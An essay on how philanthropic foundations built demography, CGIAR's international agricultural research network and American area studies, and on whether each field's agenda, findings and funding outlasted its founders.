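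In the early 1980s USAID asked the National Academy of Sciences to reassess the evidence on population growth and economic development. The academy had already published two studies of the subject, one in 1963 with money from the Population Council and one in 1971 with money from USAID. The Rockefeller and Hewlett foundations helped to pay for the new study, which appeared as the National Research Council's *Population Growth and Economic Development* (1986). Samuel Preston, who was mainly responsible for the first draft, worked at the University of Pennsylvania's population centre. Another member of the working group came from Michigan's population centre, and two came from the World Bank, which had paid for Coale and Hoover's work. If funders could prevent a field from questioning their case, this group should have been among the least likely to question it.

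The group decided that slower population growth would "on balance" help most developing countries, but found "little support" for either the most alarmist or the most complacent views. It estimated the size of the benefit with a simple formula:

extra growth in income per head ≈ 0.5 × reduction in population growth

The 0.5 comes from economists' estimates of how much output rises with the number of workers. If a country has 1 percent fewer workers but the same capital, it produces about 0.5 percent less, but 1 percent fewer people share the output, so each has about 0.5 percent more. Suppose the birth rate falls from 37 to 27 per 1,000 people, which slows population growth by one percentage point a year. After thirty years, income per head is about 16 percent higher than it would otherwise have been (1.005³⁰ ≈ 1.16). The National Research Council considered this substantial but not nearly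 enough to make a poor country rich.

Coale and Hoover's figure had been 40 percent, but the comparison is unfair to them because they assumed that births would fall by half. Under the 1986 formula, halving a birth rate of 37 would give a gain of about 32 percent if the fall were immediate, and less with the gradual fall that would occur in practice. The new estimate was therefore lower than theirs, but by less than the difference between the two headline figures.

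The larger differences were in the reasons. Coale and Hoover's argument had relied on smaller families saving more, but the working group found little evidence that a country's savings rate depended on its population growth. The group also rejected much of the fear about running out of minerals and fuels. It argued that slower population growth would mostly delay their use, and that higher prices had been very successful in producing alternatives. It saw a better case for slower growth where nobody owned a resource, as with air, water and some forests, because there was no price to discourage use. Slower growth would probably also raise spending on each child's education and reduce inequality. But the group found no convincing evidence that slower growth would speed up school enrolment in general, and did not expect it to consistently reduce urban unemployment.

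The group thought markets and government policies mattered far more than population. In China, real rural income per head rose by 15 percent a year between 1979 and 1984. The government was severely penalising large families, but the group thought the government's farm reforms probably accounted for much more of the gain. The group was also reluctant to support drastic legal or financial limits on childbearing, because these would do individuals great harm for benefits that nobody could measure well.

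The group still recommended family planning, which the founders had wanted governments to provide, even though much of the founders' argument for it had not held up. It argued that contraception helped couples to have the number of children they wanted, and that this was worth paying for whatever its effect on economic growth. Its evidence included the unwanted childbearing that the World Fertility Survey, an international programme of interviews, had found in poor countries.

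Allen Kelley, an economist at Duke University, presented the report as a "revisionist interpretation" in *The Population Explosion* (1986), a talk to a society of plant scientists. Simon thought it had repudiated Coale and Hoover and come close to his own view. That seems right about savings and minerals, but the group did not think the inventions and reforms that population growth encouraged were large enough to offset its costs. Nor did it think countries needed population growth to get them. Outside a few scholarly reviews, hardly anyone paid attention to the report, according to *Can There Be Too Much Human Capital?*

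### Demographers' criticism of their own field

In the 1980s, demographers and historians also began to ask how patrons had influenced the field's theories. Greenhalgh (1996), in *The Social Construction of Population Science*, summarised the views of three of them and added her own. Dennis Hodgson thought that demography's ties to Cold War foreign policy had narrowed its theory. Paul Demeny objected that researchers close to the family planning agencies had studied how to run programmes and neglected people's wishes and circumstances. Simon Szreter argued that demographic transition theory had lasted so long after it was out of date because it suited policy makers better than scholars.

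Greenhalgh was more sympathetic. Demography arrived too late to get its own departments in most American universities, so it had to look like a pure science to gain respect. But most of its money came from governments, and to a lesser extent foundations and international bodies, that wanted action. She found an unusually frank admission of this in a standard 1959 textbook edited by Otis Dudley Duncan and Philip Hauser, who later directed Chicago's Ford-funded centre. Duncan and Hauser insisted that demographers should leave policy to others, but conceded that in practice building a science was "a subordinate and less than autonomous motive". Greenhalgh thought that other social sciences had faced similar pressures and that demographers had few attractive alternatives.

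These critics could publish their work, and the founders' own institution, the Population Council, issued Demeny's *Social science and population policy* (1988) as a working paper. But Greenhalgh observed that most of the critics, herself included, worked on the edges of demography and at least partly in another discipline. She also thought feminism had had hardly any visible effect on the field, although it had transformed population policy by the time her article appeared.

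### Cairo, 1994

At the UN's population conference in Cairo, delegates from 179 countries agreed that population policies must protect women's rights and improve their opportunities. The main goal changed from lower birth rates to reproductive health, which covers contraception and women's wider medical needs. Women's organisations from rich and poor countries had spent about two years preparing for the conference.

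Elkind (2015), in *How Foundations’ Field-Building Helped the Reproductive Health Movement*, examined 8,103 grants that five foundations made between 1990 and 2005, and interviewed people who worked at the foundations. Ford, Rockefeller and MacArthur supported the campaign before Cairo. Besides making grants, foundations introduced campaigners to useful people, lobbied governments, employed some campaigners as staff and intervened to get the movement access to the UN's negotiations. Elkind does not consider the foundations the most important actors, but thinks their support at critical moments was instrumental.

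Elkind found that two of the five foundations actively promoted reproductive health, while the other three resisted the movement but inadvertently advanced its ideas. Since three of the five helped the Cairo campaign, at least one of those must also have resisted the movement in some way.

Ford and Rockefeller had helped to establish the approach that the Cairo campaign overturned. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, women on Ford's staff largely drove the change there. Cairo is therefore weak evidence that the field had become independent, because researchers and charities that simply followed the foundations would have moved from birth rates to women's health at about the same time as those who had changed their minds.

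### The end of USAID's surveys

USAID's population money also produced some of the best data on poor countries. From 1984 it funded the Demographic and Health Surveys. Like the Population Council's surveys in the 1960s, these covered contraception, but they also covered child deaths, vaccination, HIV and much else. The programme carried out more than 450 surveys in over 90 countries and let researchers use the results for free, according to Abdel Ghany's *Written evidence* (2026) to a committee of the British Parliament. The UN's population estimates depend heavily on the surveys. In the least developed countries, they supply 57 percent of the data on deaths of children under five and 24 percent of the data on fertility, according to PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026). PRB was formerly the Population Reference Bureau, which campaigned for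 eugenics and population control in the mid-twentieth century.

In early 2025 the Trump administration ended the programme. It cancelled a $236.8 million contract with the company ICF that should have run until 2029 (Jerving 2026, *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut*). The cancellation affected about 60 planned surveys, including those already under way in 25 countries. For several months, researchers could not request data for new projects, and some shared copies without permission because they feared the archive would disappear.

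That July, the Gates Foundation granted $39 million over 35 months, and Bloomberg Philanthropies added $4 million. The Gates grant comes to about $13 million a year, compared with $47 million a year under the cancelled contract. It keeps the archive open and helps to finish some of the interrupted surveys, of which 15 were under way in May 2026. Some countries and other donors are also paying for surveys. But Abdel Ghany notes that ICF has stopped training local staff and researching better methods, and that no one has set up a governing body for the programme.

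Gates took on some of the government's costs, reversing the shift of the 1960s, when the government took on costs that foundations had carried. Gates has not promised to continue after its grant ends in June 2028, and its representative Jacob Adetunji told demographers that he did not know what would follow. A UN task force plans to report on long-term solutions in March 2027. American aid could also recover. The Center for Global Development's *If the New Congress Restores US Aid Levels* (2026) notes that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January and will have more room to support larger aid budgets. But Congress may have trouble getting the money spent. Public Citizen's *Trump Administration Signals Intent to Bypass Congress* (2026) found signs in a budget document that the administration intended to withhold family planning money that Congress had already approved.

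The university centres have a different government funder, NICHD, which still supports those at Michigan, Pennsylvania and North Carolina, according to the website of the Population Dynamics Research Centers. But they are also vulnerable to federal decisions. The Association of Population Centers' *2025 APC Resource Guide* (2025) lists the National Science Foundation and USAID as other important sources of federal money, and says that researchers rely on data from the Census Bureau and other federal agencies. The Population Council's founder died in 1978, but the Council was still funding research on contraceptives and advising family planning programmes abroad when Merchant described it in 2021.

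### Demography on the four tests

Demography passes the funding test in the sense that it no longer depends on its founders' grants. By 2003, foundations of all kinds supplied less than a third of the income of the centres that reported figures. But most of their remaining income came from one government, and the end of the surveys shows how much damage can follow when a single successor funder withdraws.

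Demography moved slowly away from its founders' agenda. NICHD (1974) listed its behavioural research on population under seven headings. Four concerned childbearing or family formation, and two concerned the consequences of population growth and possible population policies. Only the seventh, on migration and where people lived, was clearly outside the founders' main interests. Greenhalgh found that 44 percent of the articles in three leading journals between 1988 and 1994 were still about fertility and closely related subjects. Only about 5 percent of those were about fertility policy or family planning programmes, though she left out the specialist family planning journals, which would have raised the figure. By 2003 all sixteen of NICHD's centres said they worked on health and the family, and at least half studied migration or the environment, but all but one still worked on fertility.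 This is a partial pass, because demographers added new questions while keeping most of the old ones.

The 1986 report is clear evidence that demographers could reach findings that contradicted their founders' views. Demographers at centres the founders had built, working partly with Rockefeller money, rejected important parts of the founders' economic argument. USAID, the successor funder, which still wanted lower birth rates, had asked for the report. But it came 28 years after Coale and Hoover's book, and by then governments had been running family planning programmes for decades based on the earlier argument.

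The survival test is harder to apply to demography because its founders never left all at once. Ford and Rockefeller were still funding population work at the time of the Cairo conference, and Hewlett and Packard were also major donors. The university centres passed the test in the sense that they survived the decline of foundation money. They had many separate grants, permanent professors and universities that contributed to their costs. The surveys had one main government donor and one contractor. When the donor withdrew, they survived only in part, and only because another foundation paid for them.

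## Agricultural research: from two foundations to an international network

While the Rockefeller and Ford foundations were paying demographers to study population growth, they were also paying plant scientists to help poor countries feed more people. By 1967 they had set up four international research centres, in the Philippines, Mexico, Nigeria and Colombia. In the 1970s governments and the World Bank took over most of the cost through a new body, the Consultative Group on International Agricultural Research, now called just CGIAR. In 2023 the network had 8,414 staff and revenue of $870 million, according to its financial report.

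The centres' wheat and rice varieties brought record harvests to parts of Asia in the late 1960s, an episode known as the Green Revolution. Supporters credit it with averting famine. Critics argue that it suited farmers who could afford fertiliser and machinery, and did much less for the poorest.

### From one programme to four centres

In 1943 the Rockefeller Foundation agreed to help the Mexican government increase farm production. It sent American scientists to a new office in the Ministry of Agriculture, where they worked mainly on maize, wheat, beans and potatoes. George Harrar, who later became the foundation's president, led the team, and Norman Borlaug ran its wheat breeding.

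Historians also see a political aim in the foundation's farm programmes. Many Americans feared that hungry peasants would turn to communism, and better harvests seemed a way to prevent rural unrest. The Mexican programme began before the Cold War, so this aim explains the programmes' later spread to Asia better than their start in Mexico.

The Rockefeller Foundation turned next to rice. Selçuk Özgediz, who had observed the network from the inside for 27 years, describes what happened in CGIAR's official history (2012). Harrar first hoped that the foundation would pay for a building and Asia's rice-growing countries would pay the running costs, but the countries were not interested. Forrest Hill, a vice-president of the Ford Foundation who commuted to New York on the same train as Harrar, offered to share the expense. The two foundations set up the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI)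 in the Philippines in 1960. Ford paid to build it, and Rockefeller provided the scientists and paid the running costs. Harrar chaired the first board, and Hill sat on it.

Mexico's president, Adolfo López Mateos, visited IRRI in 1962 and wanted a similar institute in Mexico. The Mexican wheat and maize work became the International Maize and Wheat Improvement Center, known by its Spanish initials CIMMYT, in 1963, and the foundation and the government reorganised it on IRRI's model in 1966. In 1967 the foundations added the International Institute of Tropical Agriculture in Nigeria and the International Center for Tropical Agriculture (CIAT) in Colombia. Each of these focused on a climate zone and worked on several foods, such as cassava, beans and yams.

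### How a centre bred a new variety

Breeders need plants that differ from one another, so a centre's first task was to collect seed. In Mexico, the foundation's staff picked up maize along the roads they drove, then sent students into remote areas by bus and donkey. The students often had to bargain with poor farmers for seed the farmers needed themselves. By 1947 the collection held about 1,500 varieties. IRRI mostly wrote to other institutes for samples, and had nearly 7,000 by the end of 1972.

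The breeders then grew the samples and looked for useful traits, such as disease resistance. They crossed two promising plants by putting pollen from one on the flowers of the other. The offspring of a cross vary widely, so the breeders planted seed from the best and chose again, for several generations, until the plants varied little.

Borlaug's team used this method to make wheat shorter. Traditional wheat is tall, and when fertiliser makes the head of grain heavy, the stalk tends to fall over. The team bred in short-stalk genes that had originated in Japan. It had a short variety by 1955 but first released short varieties to Mexican farmers about seven years later, which is longer than most grants last. IRRI released a short rice, IR8, in 1966.

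A crop variety that thrives in one place may fail in another. The centres therefore sent seed to government researchers in many countries, who tested it in local fields, chose the varieties that grew well there and multiplied the seed for farmers. Within ten years of their arrival, the new wheats covered 60 percent of the wheat land in India and Pakistan. Pakistan's wheat harvest grew by about 80 percent between 1966 and 1971, though farmers were also using more fertiliser and irrigation.

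Farmers who adopted a better variety stopped planting their old ones, which breeders might need later. The Rockefeller Foundation's own maize breeders saw this problem early, and in 1952 they warned that their new varieties would displace local ones and wipe some of them out. They thought they had a duty to preserve the old seed, and by 1955 collectors working with the foundation had gathered more than 11,000 samples of maize from across the Americas. The breeders hoped for an endowment to look after the seed, but donors much preferred to pay for new varieties and none came forward, so the foundation reluctantly covered the cost. In 1967 the scientist who took charge of the collection at CIMMYT found seed in tin cans, broken refrigeration and no proper inventory.

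### The meetings at Bellagio

Two foundations could not pay for four growing centres indefinitely. Lowell Hardin, an agricultural economist at Ford, recalled in *Lowell S. Hardin* that the foundations provided $2.3 million for the centres in 1969. By 1971 each foundation was spending about $3 million a year, partly because the centres in Nigeria and Colombia were starting up. The four core budgets came to $10 million that year, and the centres expected to need $16 million by 1975. To cover that amount each year from an endowment that spent 5 percent annually, the foundations would have had to give $320 million at once.

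In April 1969 Harrar invited 16 leaders of aid agencies and eight agricultural experts to Bellagio, the Rockefeller villa on Lake Como where population experts would meet four years later. The guests included Robert McNamara, president of the World Bank, and John Hannah, the head of USAID. Nobody took minutes. Hardin, one of the eight experts, remarked that there were no women, although women produce much of the food in poor countries.

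Most aid agencies at the time preferred to send food rather than pay for research. Gary Toenniessen, who later led the Rockefeller Foundation's work on food, told the foundation that food aid had political support because it helped American farmers and shippers, while research on foreign rice might eventually shrink their markets. The hosts therefore had to persuade their guests. Hill told them that Indian farmers wanted the new wheat so badly that guards had to watch the seed plots day and night. When the experts reported that rice research had earned returns of more than 50 percent, McNamara promised to help raise the money. Hannah suggested that the United States might give a dollar for every three from other donors.

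McNamara was relying on experts the founders had chosen, some of whom, including Hill and Hardin, worked for the founders. But the harvests in Asia gave him some independent reason to believe them. The experts also warned that large landowners might gain more than small farmers, and that intensive cropping could exhaust soil and water. The group decided that the need for food outweighed these risks, and agreed that donors should fully fund the four centres and create another six to twelve.

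That October, McNamara proposed to the heads of two UN agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the UN Development Programme, that they join the World Bank in organising long-term support. He wanted the three agencies to raise money and leave the design and management of research to others. Officials and scientists worked out the details at three more meetings. At the last of these they considered five studies of possible new projects. The foundations had prepared four of them, so they were still helping to decide what would be funded while they passed the cost to other funders.

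### CGIAR and its scientific advisers

CGIAR held its first formal meeting in May 1971. Its 17 founding members were mostly governments and international agencies, but Ford and Rockefeller also joined. Özgediz describes the founders as "going public" with their investment. The World Bank supplied the chairman and the secretary. CGIAR was an informal club with no legal status, and it made decisions by consensus. Each centre remained independent, with its own board, and each donor chose which centres to fund.

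Most of the donors' representatives were not scientists, so they appointed a Technical Advisory Committee to recommend priorities. Half of its members had to come from developing countries. John Crawford, an Australian economist who advised McNamara, chaired it. Harrar, the president of the Rockefeller Foundation, was also a member, and so helped advise the foundation's successors on what to fund.

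At its first meeting, the committee listed subjects that existing institutes had neglected, including millet, animal diseases in Africa and the use of water. It then asked experts to study them. The committee was hard to satisfy, and between 1971 and 1976 it considered fish farming eleven times, vegetables nine times and the water buffalo seven times. Its strategy, which the donors endorsed in 1973, gave top priority to cereals, legumes such as beans and lentils, and the starchy crops potato and cassava. Cattle and other grazing animals came next.

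Donors usually followed the committee's advice, partly because the World Bank acted as "balancing donor", filling gaps between what the committee recommended for a centre and what other donors had given. The Bank gave a total of $54.9 million in CGIAR's first decade, according to CGIAR's official history. Toenniessen remembers McNamara agreeing to $50 million a year without restrictions, but was probably thinking of a later period.

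The network had 13 centres by 1980 and 18 by the early 1990s, before mergers and a closure reduced the number. It had 29 donors in 1980 and 62 in 2002. The founders' share of the income fell quickly. In 1971 their combined $6 million equalled about 60 percent of the centres' core budgets. From 1971 to 1980 they gave $44.4 million, which was 10 percent of the ten largest donors' contributions and so a smaller share of the total. The United States gave three times as much.

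The two foundations continued to give during that decade, averaging $4.4 million a year, a little less than they had been spending at the start. Meanwhile, the budget grew to $141 million in 1980. If they gave their average amount that year, it was about 3 percent of the budget. Neither has been among the ten largest donors in any decade since.

### Unrestricted and earmarked money

CGIAR calls core support *unrestricted* money. *Earmarked*, or restricted, money may go only to a centre or project that the donor has named. Earmarked money made up about 36 percent of the network's funding in 1992 and close to 60 percent a decade later. Over CGIAR's first forty years, the unrestricted share fell from 70 percent to 30 percent.

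Donors had always been free to ignore the advisory committee, and some did so even in the 1970s. When CGIAR hesitated to start a centre for food policy, Canada's International Development Research Centre and two other members set one up anyway, and CGIAR later admitted the centre to its network. In the late 1980s, donors decided to add forestry before the committee had finished the study they had requested. The committee then recommended a single forestry institute, but the donors chose two.

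The additional centres did not bring the extra money people had expected. The network needed $332 million for 1992, but donors pledged only $251 million. During the 1990s the World Bank also stopped filling gaps and began to match what other donors gave. In a hypothetical case, the committee recommends $9 million for each of two centres, and the other donors give $8 million to the first and $4 million to the second. To fill the gaps, the Bank would give $1 million to the first centre and $5 million to the second, but under matching it would give more to the first.

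| World Bank's rule (illustrative) | Popular centre | Unpopular centre | Cost to the Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fills the gap | $8m + $1m = $9m | $4m + $5m = $9m | $6m |
| Adds $1 for every $2 from others | $8m + $4m = $12m | $4m + $2m = $6m | $6m |

The Bank spends the same amount under both rules. Under the first, both centres receive what the scientists recommended. Under the second, the popular centre ends up with twice as much as the other, so directors have a reason to ask what donors would like. Özgediz reports that this happened across the network, where the most popular activities began to receive the most money although the committee had not necessarily ranked them highest.

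Earmarking also suits plant breeding badly, because a breeder who needs seven years to produce a variety may have to rely on a series of short grants. The economist Uma Lele wrote in Rural 21's *Moving towards “One CGIAR”* (2021) that independent scientific advice had "inadvertently" become secondary to donors' wish to choose projects that promised quick results.

CGIAR has tried to reverse this. In 2010 it opened a central fund with two "windows", one for unrestricted money and one for large research programmes. Donors also wanted to send money through the fund to centres of their choice, so CGIAR added a third window, which largely undermined the fund's aim. In 2023 Window 1 supplied $302 million, or 35 percent of revenue, while Window 3 supplied 24 percent and direct grants to centres supplied 37 percent. Even within Window 1, donors may direct some of their money to particular programmes.

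The pattern is similar at individual centres. CIAT has since formed an alliance with Bioversity International. The two spent $187.1 million in 2024, of which $112.3 million came from direct grants and Window 3, according to their *Alliance Finances*. Even in its more optimistic budget plan for 2025, CGIAR expected $442 million in pooled money and $780 million in earmarked money, which would have made the pooled share only about 36 percent.

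### Did the founders' model outlast their money?

The Ford and Rockefeller foundations wanted scientists at a central institute to breed better seed for farmers, and governments to spread it over a large area. Historians of CGIAR argue that this model survived long after the two foundations had become minor donors. When the advisory committee found a neglected problem, it usually proposed another international centre with a list of crops to improve.

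The historians' best examples are cases where the model fitted badly. Breeders at CIAT tried to develop a higher-yielding bean for Central America, where people liked to eat many kinds of bean and grew them in very varied fields. They looked for one ideal plant to suit as many farms as possible, because that approach had worked for wheat and rice. Research agendas set by sponsors other than foundations can also outlive those sponsors. Until the 1990s, the rice research centre in West Africa concentrated on areas that colonial governments had marked out for rice, and served European commercial interests more than local farmers.

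Host governments also shaped the centres, but they mostly used their influence to decide whether a centre would exist and where. López Mateos, who pressed for CIMMYT, had asked for an institute like IRRI, so his influence spread the founders' model further. Older histories understate how much Mexican agronomists contributed to CIMMYT's work. When CGIAR wanted to open a centre in India in 1972 for crops grown in dry regions, anti-American feeling there was strong. Indira Gandhi, the prime minister, could accept the centre partly because she could present it as international, and it served her own plans for national development. China kept a vegetable research centre in Taiwan out of the network.

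The model may also have lasted because it worked, which gave donors good reason to keep funding it. CGIAR's official history cites a 2003 estimate that, without the network's crop breeding, developing countries would have produced 7 to 8 percent less food, and 13 to 15 million more children would have been malnourished. Lele, who is critical of CGIAR's management, agrees that its proven successes are mostly in improved seed, along with some policy research.

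CGIAR's research subjects have changed a great deal, however. In the late 1980s the independent Brundtland Commission on the environment drew attention to sustainable development, and by 1993 CGIAR had taken in or founded centres for irrigation, fisheries and forests. It later added programmes on gender and climate change. In 2003 the World Bank's evaluators complained that the network had become "less focused", because a smaller share of its money went to raising farm productivity. Twenty years later, the research group responsible for plant genetics spent only 26 percent of the pooled money for CGIAR's joint programmes. Earmarked grants may have been divided differently among subjects.

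Scientists at the centres probably wanted some of these changes, but donors had a large part in them, as the forestry decision shows. CGIAR's researchers gradually stopped following the research agenda that Ford and Rockefeller had helped to set, but they were not free to set their own, because more and more of their funding was tied to priorities chosen by others.

### The Gates Foundation and One CGIAR

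The much larger Gates Foundation began funding the network in 2004 and had given it $218.7 million by the end of 2010. That averages about $31 million a year, or roughly 5 percent of what CGIAR received in 2009. Gates was the sixth-largest donor of the decade, although it gave nothing in the first three years.

In 2019 CGIAR's donors and centres agreed to a reform called One CGIAR. The plan was to merge 15 legally independent centres into one legal entity, and some of the biggest funders, notably Gates, pushed for it, according to Global Issues' *‘One CGIAR’ with Two Tiers of Influence* (2020). A governance review by CGIAR (2023) describes the aims as a sharper mission, unified governance and more pooled funding. Pooled funding would give a centre some independence by freeing it from dozens of small contracts, but the centre would also have to accept priorities set by a council on which the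 large donors vote.

The centres resisted a full merger. When Lele wrote in 2021, three of them were undecided about joining. The boards of 12 centres approved an integration agreement in February 2023, but the centres stayed legally separate. CGIAR's council has since admitted that building trust among organisations that used to compete is a "huge challenge".

In June 2026 a new board took over, made up of the chairs of 12 centres and six independent members, according to CGIAR. The proposal for this board, which CGIAR published before the change, required the centres' chairs to keep their majority even if the board later shrinks. The reform that began with the largest funders has therefore left the centres in control of the board. The donors still have their own council, which sets priorities for the pooled money. The participants' list in CGIAR's *Chair’s Summary* (2026) includes Gates,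 the World Bank and the United States among the council's voting members, but not Ford or Rockefeller.

### The loss of American aid

The United States was CGIAR's largest donor in its first two decades and again from 2001 to 2010. Before 2025, USAID was spending about $150 million a year on agricultural science at universities, companies and international centres, according to the Pulitzer Center's *For the World's Food Supply, Federal Funding Cuts Have Long-Term Impacts* (2026). The Trump administration then froze this money and dismantled the agency. An American official who helped close the programmes called USAID "one of the foundational partners" of CGIAR and expected the centres to suffer, according to Agri-Pulse's *Inside the hail mary to save USAID's ag innovation work*.

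The withdrawal left CIMMYT, one of the centres affected, with a $60 million gap in its budget, equal to about 45 percent of its 2023 revenue. Its staff look after more than 150,000 types of wheat and maize seed, including some that no longer exist anywhere else, and watch for new crop diseases. Bayer, the world's largest seed company, relies on CIMMYT for early warning of those diseases, even though it spends nearly $2.5 billion a year on its own research.

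During 2025 CIMMYT's director noticed more visits from Chinese scientists, businesses and officials. Mexican officials worried publicly that China might ask the centre to move closer to China in return for money. In November the State Department told Congress that such a deal would give China valuable data, and promised CIMMYT $32 million from a fund for countering Chinese influence. This one-time funding covered about half the funding gap. Francisco Bencosme, a former USAID official, pointed out that the fund was not meant to support food research and might provide nothing the following year.

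CIMMYT was lucky that a rival power took an interest in it, since a centre working on cassava or fish could not count on the same rescue. The episode resembles the 1960s, when fear of communism helped to make Asian rice an American concern. CGIAR seems to understand what persuades Washington. In a document making its case to the United States, it emphasises that about 60 percent of American wheat descends from its breeding material, and estimates that American farmers have gained $15 billion or more since 1971. This is not dishonest, but a network that began by helping poor countries now has a reason to favour crops that rich donors also grow.

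Some American money may return. In January 2026 negotiators from both houses of Congress agreed on a spending bill with $175 million for agricultural research, and the House passed it. But in August 2025 the administration had cancelled money that Congress had approved for the same purpose. American officials still attended the council's meeting in June.

### CGIAR on the four tests

CGIAR outgrew its dependence on its founders' money more clearly than demography did. Within ten years, the founders' share of its income fell from more than half to less than a tenth, and several other funders replaced them. In 2024 the accounts of CGIAR's central office recorded a gift from the Rockefeller Foundation for work at a climate conference. Together with a grant from another donor, it came to $49,000. The foundation may also give to individual centres, but it can no longer direct the network.

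CGIAR only partly passes the test on agenda. It later took up forests, gender and climate change, which were not on the advisory committee's first list of subjects, but it still uses the founders' basic method, research at central institutes. The larger weakness is that earmarking let other donors choose the questions, and the scientific committee that might have protected researchers from those donors lost most of its influence.

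The evidence on findings is mixed. The founders' main claim, that better seed would produce much more food, has held up well, but people inside the network have also published conclusions its founders would not have welcomed, beginning with the maize breeders' warning in 1952. In 2004 CGIAR closed a centre for strengthening national research systems after reviewers found that it had achieved only modest results in twenty years. In June 2026 the chair of CGIAR's council, Renaud Seligmann, wrote that the Green Revolution had fed billions of people "at a high cost to planetary and human health". But CGIAR and its donors commissioned many of the studies that measured its benefits, and they needed good results to justify the next budget. Much of the criticism that the poorest farmers gained little has come from historians and social scientists outside the centres.

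CGIAR also passes the survival test, since all four original centres still exist more than fifty years after the founders stopped being their main funders. The founders left gradually and had recruited their replacements first, so the centres never had to manage without a large donor. The American withdrawal was much more abrupt. The demographers' surveys lost their main donor and stopped for months, whereas CGIAR still had other governments, the World Bank and Gates. Having several donors gives an individual centre only limited protection, because donors cannot easily move grants earmarked for one centre to another that has just lost almost half its income.

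## Area studies: scholars who turned against the purposes they were funded for

Area studies is research and teaching organised around a region of the world, such as the Middle East or Southeast Asia, rather than around a discipline such as economics. A Russian studies centre might bring together an economist, a historian and a literary critic who all read Russian. American universities opened many of these centres in the 25 years after the Second World War, when their government had taken on commitments in places few Americans knew much about. The Rockefeller Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation were the first to pay for them. The Ford Foundation then spent far more than either, and from 1958 the federal government shared the cost. By the late 1960s, many of the field's younger scholars were publicly opposing American policy in the regions they had learned to study.

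### Rockefeller, Carnegie and Ford

The foundations began supporting research on foreign regions well before the Cold War. Lockman (2016), in *Field Notes*, a history of American research on the Middle East, dates this support to the later 1920s. Some of the money went directly to universities and scholars, and some went through the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), a federation of scholarly associations. The funding helped people from several disciplines work together on one region and teach its languages.

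During the Second World War the government suddenly needed people who understood foreign countries. The army sent thousands of recruits to campuses to learn foreign languages and cultures, and professors analysed other countries for the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the wartime intelligence agency. Many people came to think universities should keep teaching this way in peacetime. Before the war ended, the Rockefeller and Carnegie foundations were planning a network of university centres with the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), which organises research across the social sciences.

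Russia was an early priority. Rockefeller gave Columbia University $250,000 over five years for a Russian Institute, which opened in 1946. Its first director, the historian Geroid Robinson, had run the Soviet section of the OSS. Carnegie gave Harvard about $750,000 over five years for a Russian Research Center, which opened in 1948 under Clyde Kluckhohn, an anthropologist best known for his work on the Navajo. In 1947 the two foundations also paid for a Near East programme at Princeton.

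Ford first funded individuals, according to Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of American donors. From the early 1950s, its fellowships paid young scholars to learn a language, take courses outside their discipline and work abroad. Ford later gave large grants to universities as well. According to an often-repeated figure, it spent $270 million on language and area studies at 34 universities between 1953 and 1966, or about $19 million a year. The total is nearly three times the $100 million Ford claimed to have invested in population work over sixteen years.

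The foundations had fairly loose aims. In Philanthropy Roundtable's account, they wanted more Americans who could make good commercial, diplomatic and military judgments about foreign regions. The Population Council had hoped its fellows would go home and recommend family planning, but Ford did not need its fellows to recommend anything in particular. It could consider its money well spent whether a fellow in Cairo later joined the State Department or taught Arabic poetry.

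### A committee without a research programme

The foundations hoped that area studies would combine several disciplines to produce a new kind of knowledge, and they relied on committees of scholars to work out what it would be. In 1946 an SSRC committee said that the world's civilisation fell into thirty or forty significant areas. Donors eventually funded fewer than ten, as the Middle East historian Cyrus Schayegh points out in a review of *Field Notes*.

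The SSRC set up a Committee on the Near and Middle East in 1951 to lead research in that field. Lockman found that the committee never formulated an effective research programme or got money from Ford, by then the field's largest patron. The ACLS had a rival plan for Middle East studies, with more language teaching and more attention to undergraduates, but the SSRC's preference for social science and graduate training prevailed.

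From the mid-1950s a reorganised committee had much more money. It helped set up language courses, research fellowships and library collections, but still found no common set of questions. Its successors kept looking until the 1980s. They worried that their field lagged behind political science, and were gloomy about its future.

Schayegh notes that common methods and themes never emerged in area studies generally. In Middle East studies, for example, a historian reading Ottoman tax registers and an economist studying Iraqi oil would have shared a region, and perhaps a language, but no question that both could work on. A demographer in 1955, by contrast, could go from one country to the next, asking how far each had got through the demographic transition.

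Lockman concludes that the basis of Middle East studies was institutional and social rather than intellectual. This limited what the founders could control. They had much influence over which regions universities taught and who learned the languages, but they had no central theory to pass on with the fellowships, as demography had with demographic transition theory. A young scholar could therefore disagree with American policy in the Middle East without first refuting the field's central theory.

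### Did the Cold War create the field?

Many historians treat area studies as a product of the Cold War. Bruce Cumings, a historian of Korea, made this case forcefully in *Boundary Displacement* (1997). He argued that foundations, universities and intelligence agencies worked so closely together after 1945 that it is hard to separate them. He drew largely on private papers and declassified files, which showed, for example, that Philip Mosely, who directed Columbia's Russian Institute in the early 1950s, held a security clearance and advised the CIA while also advising foundations.

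Other evidence from Harvard supports Cumings. The Air Force paid the Russian Research Center to interview Soviet refugees in the early 1950s. Sigmund Diamond's *Compromised Campus* (1992) describes how Carnegie officers pressed Harvard in 1948 to remove the centre's associate director, the historian H. Stuart Hughes, because he was campaigning for Henry Wallace, a left-wing candidate for president. Hughes gave up the post. This is a clear case of donor control, though Carnegie objected to Hughes's politics and not his research.

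Lockman used different records, the archives of foundations, scholarly organisations and universities, to trace the field's funding. He found that foundations launched the field and sustained it until 1958, while Washington contributed little. He accepts that the Cold War affected the field's priorities, but the officers who made the grants also wanted to advance the social sciences and humanities and to inform the public, at a time when American universities were expanding broadly. Earlier scholars such as the political theorist Timothy Mitchell had recognised that area studies had roots before the Second World War, but treated the war as a sharp break.

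Schayegh admires the archival work but thinks Lockman understates how much foundations and government shared people and goals. In his view, foundations also acted with American strategic interests in mind, which would explain their special attention to Russia and East Asia. He adds that Latin America was the first region American scholars studied in this way, before 1914, when the United States already had imperial interests there. Dating the field's origins earlier therefore doesn't show that it was independent of foreign policy.

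Lockman's archives show who paid, and they make it hard to argue that the state created area studies. They are weaker evidence of motive, since a foundation officer who wanted both scholarship and national advantage would emphasise scholarship when writing to professors. Cumings's files have the opposite bias, because people with intelligence connections leave papers about intelligence. The two historians also started with different fields. Large-scale funding reached Middle East studies only in the mid-1950s, so a historian who starts there will probably find less evidence of strategy than one who starts with the Russian centres.

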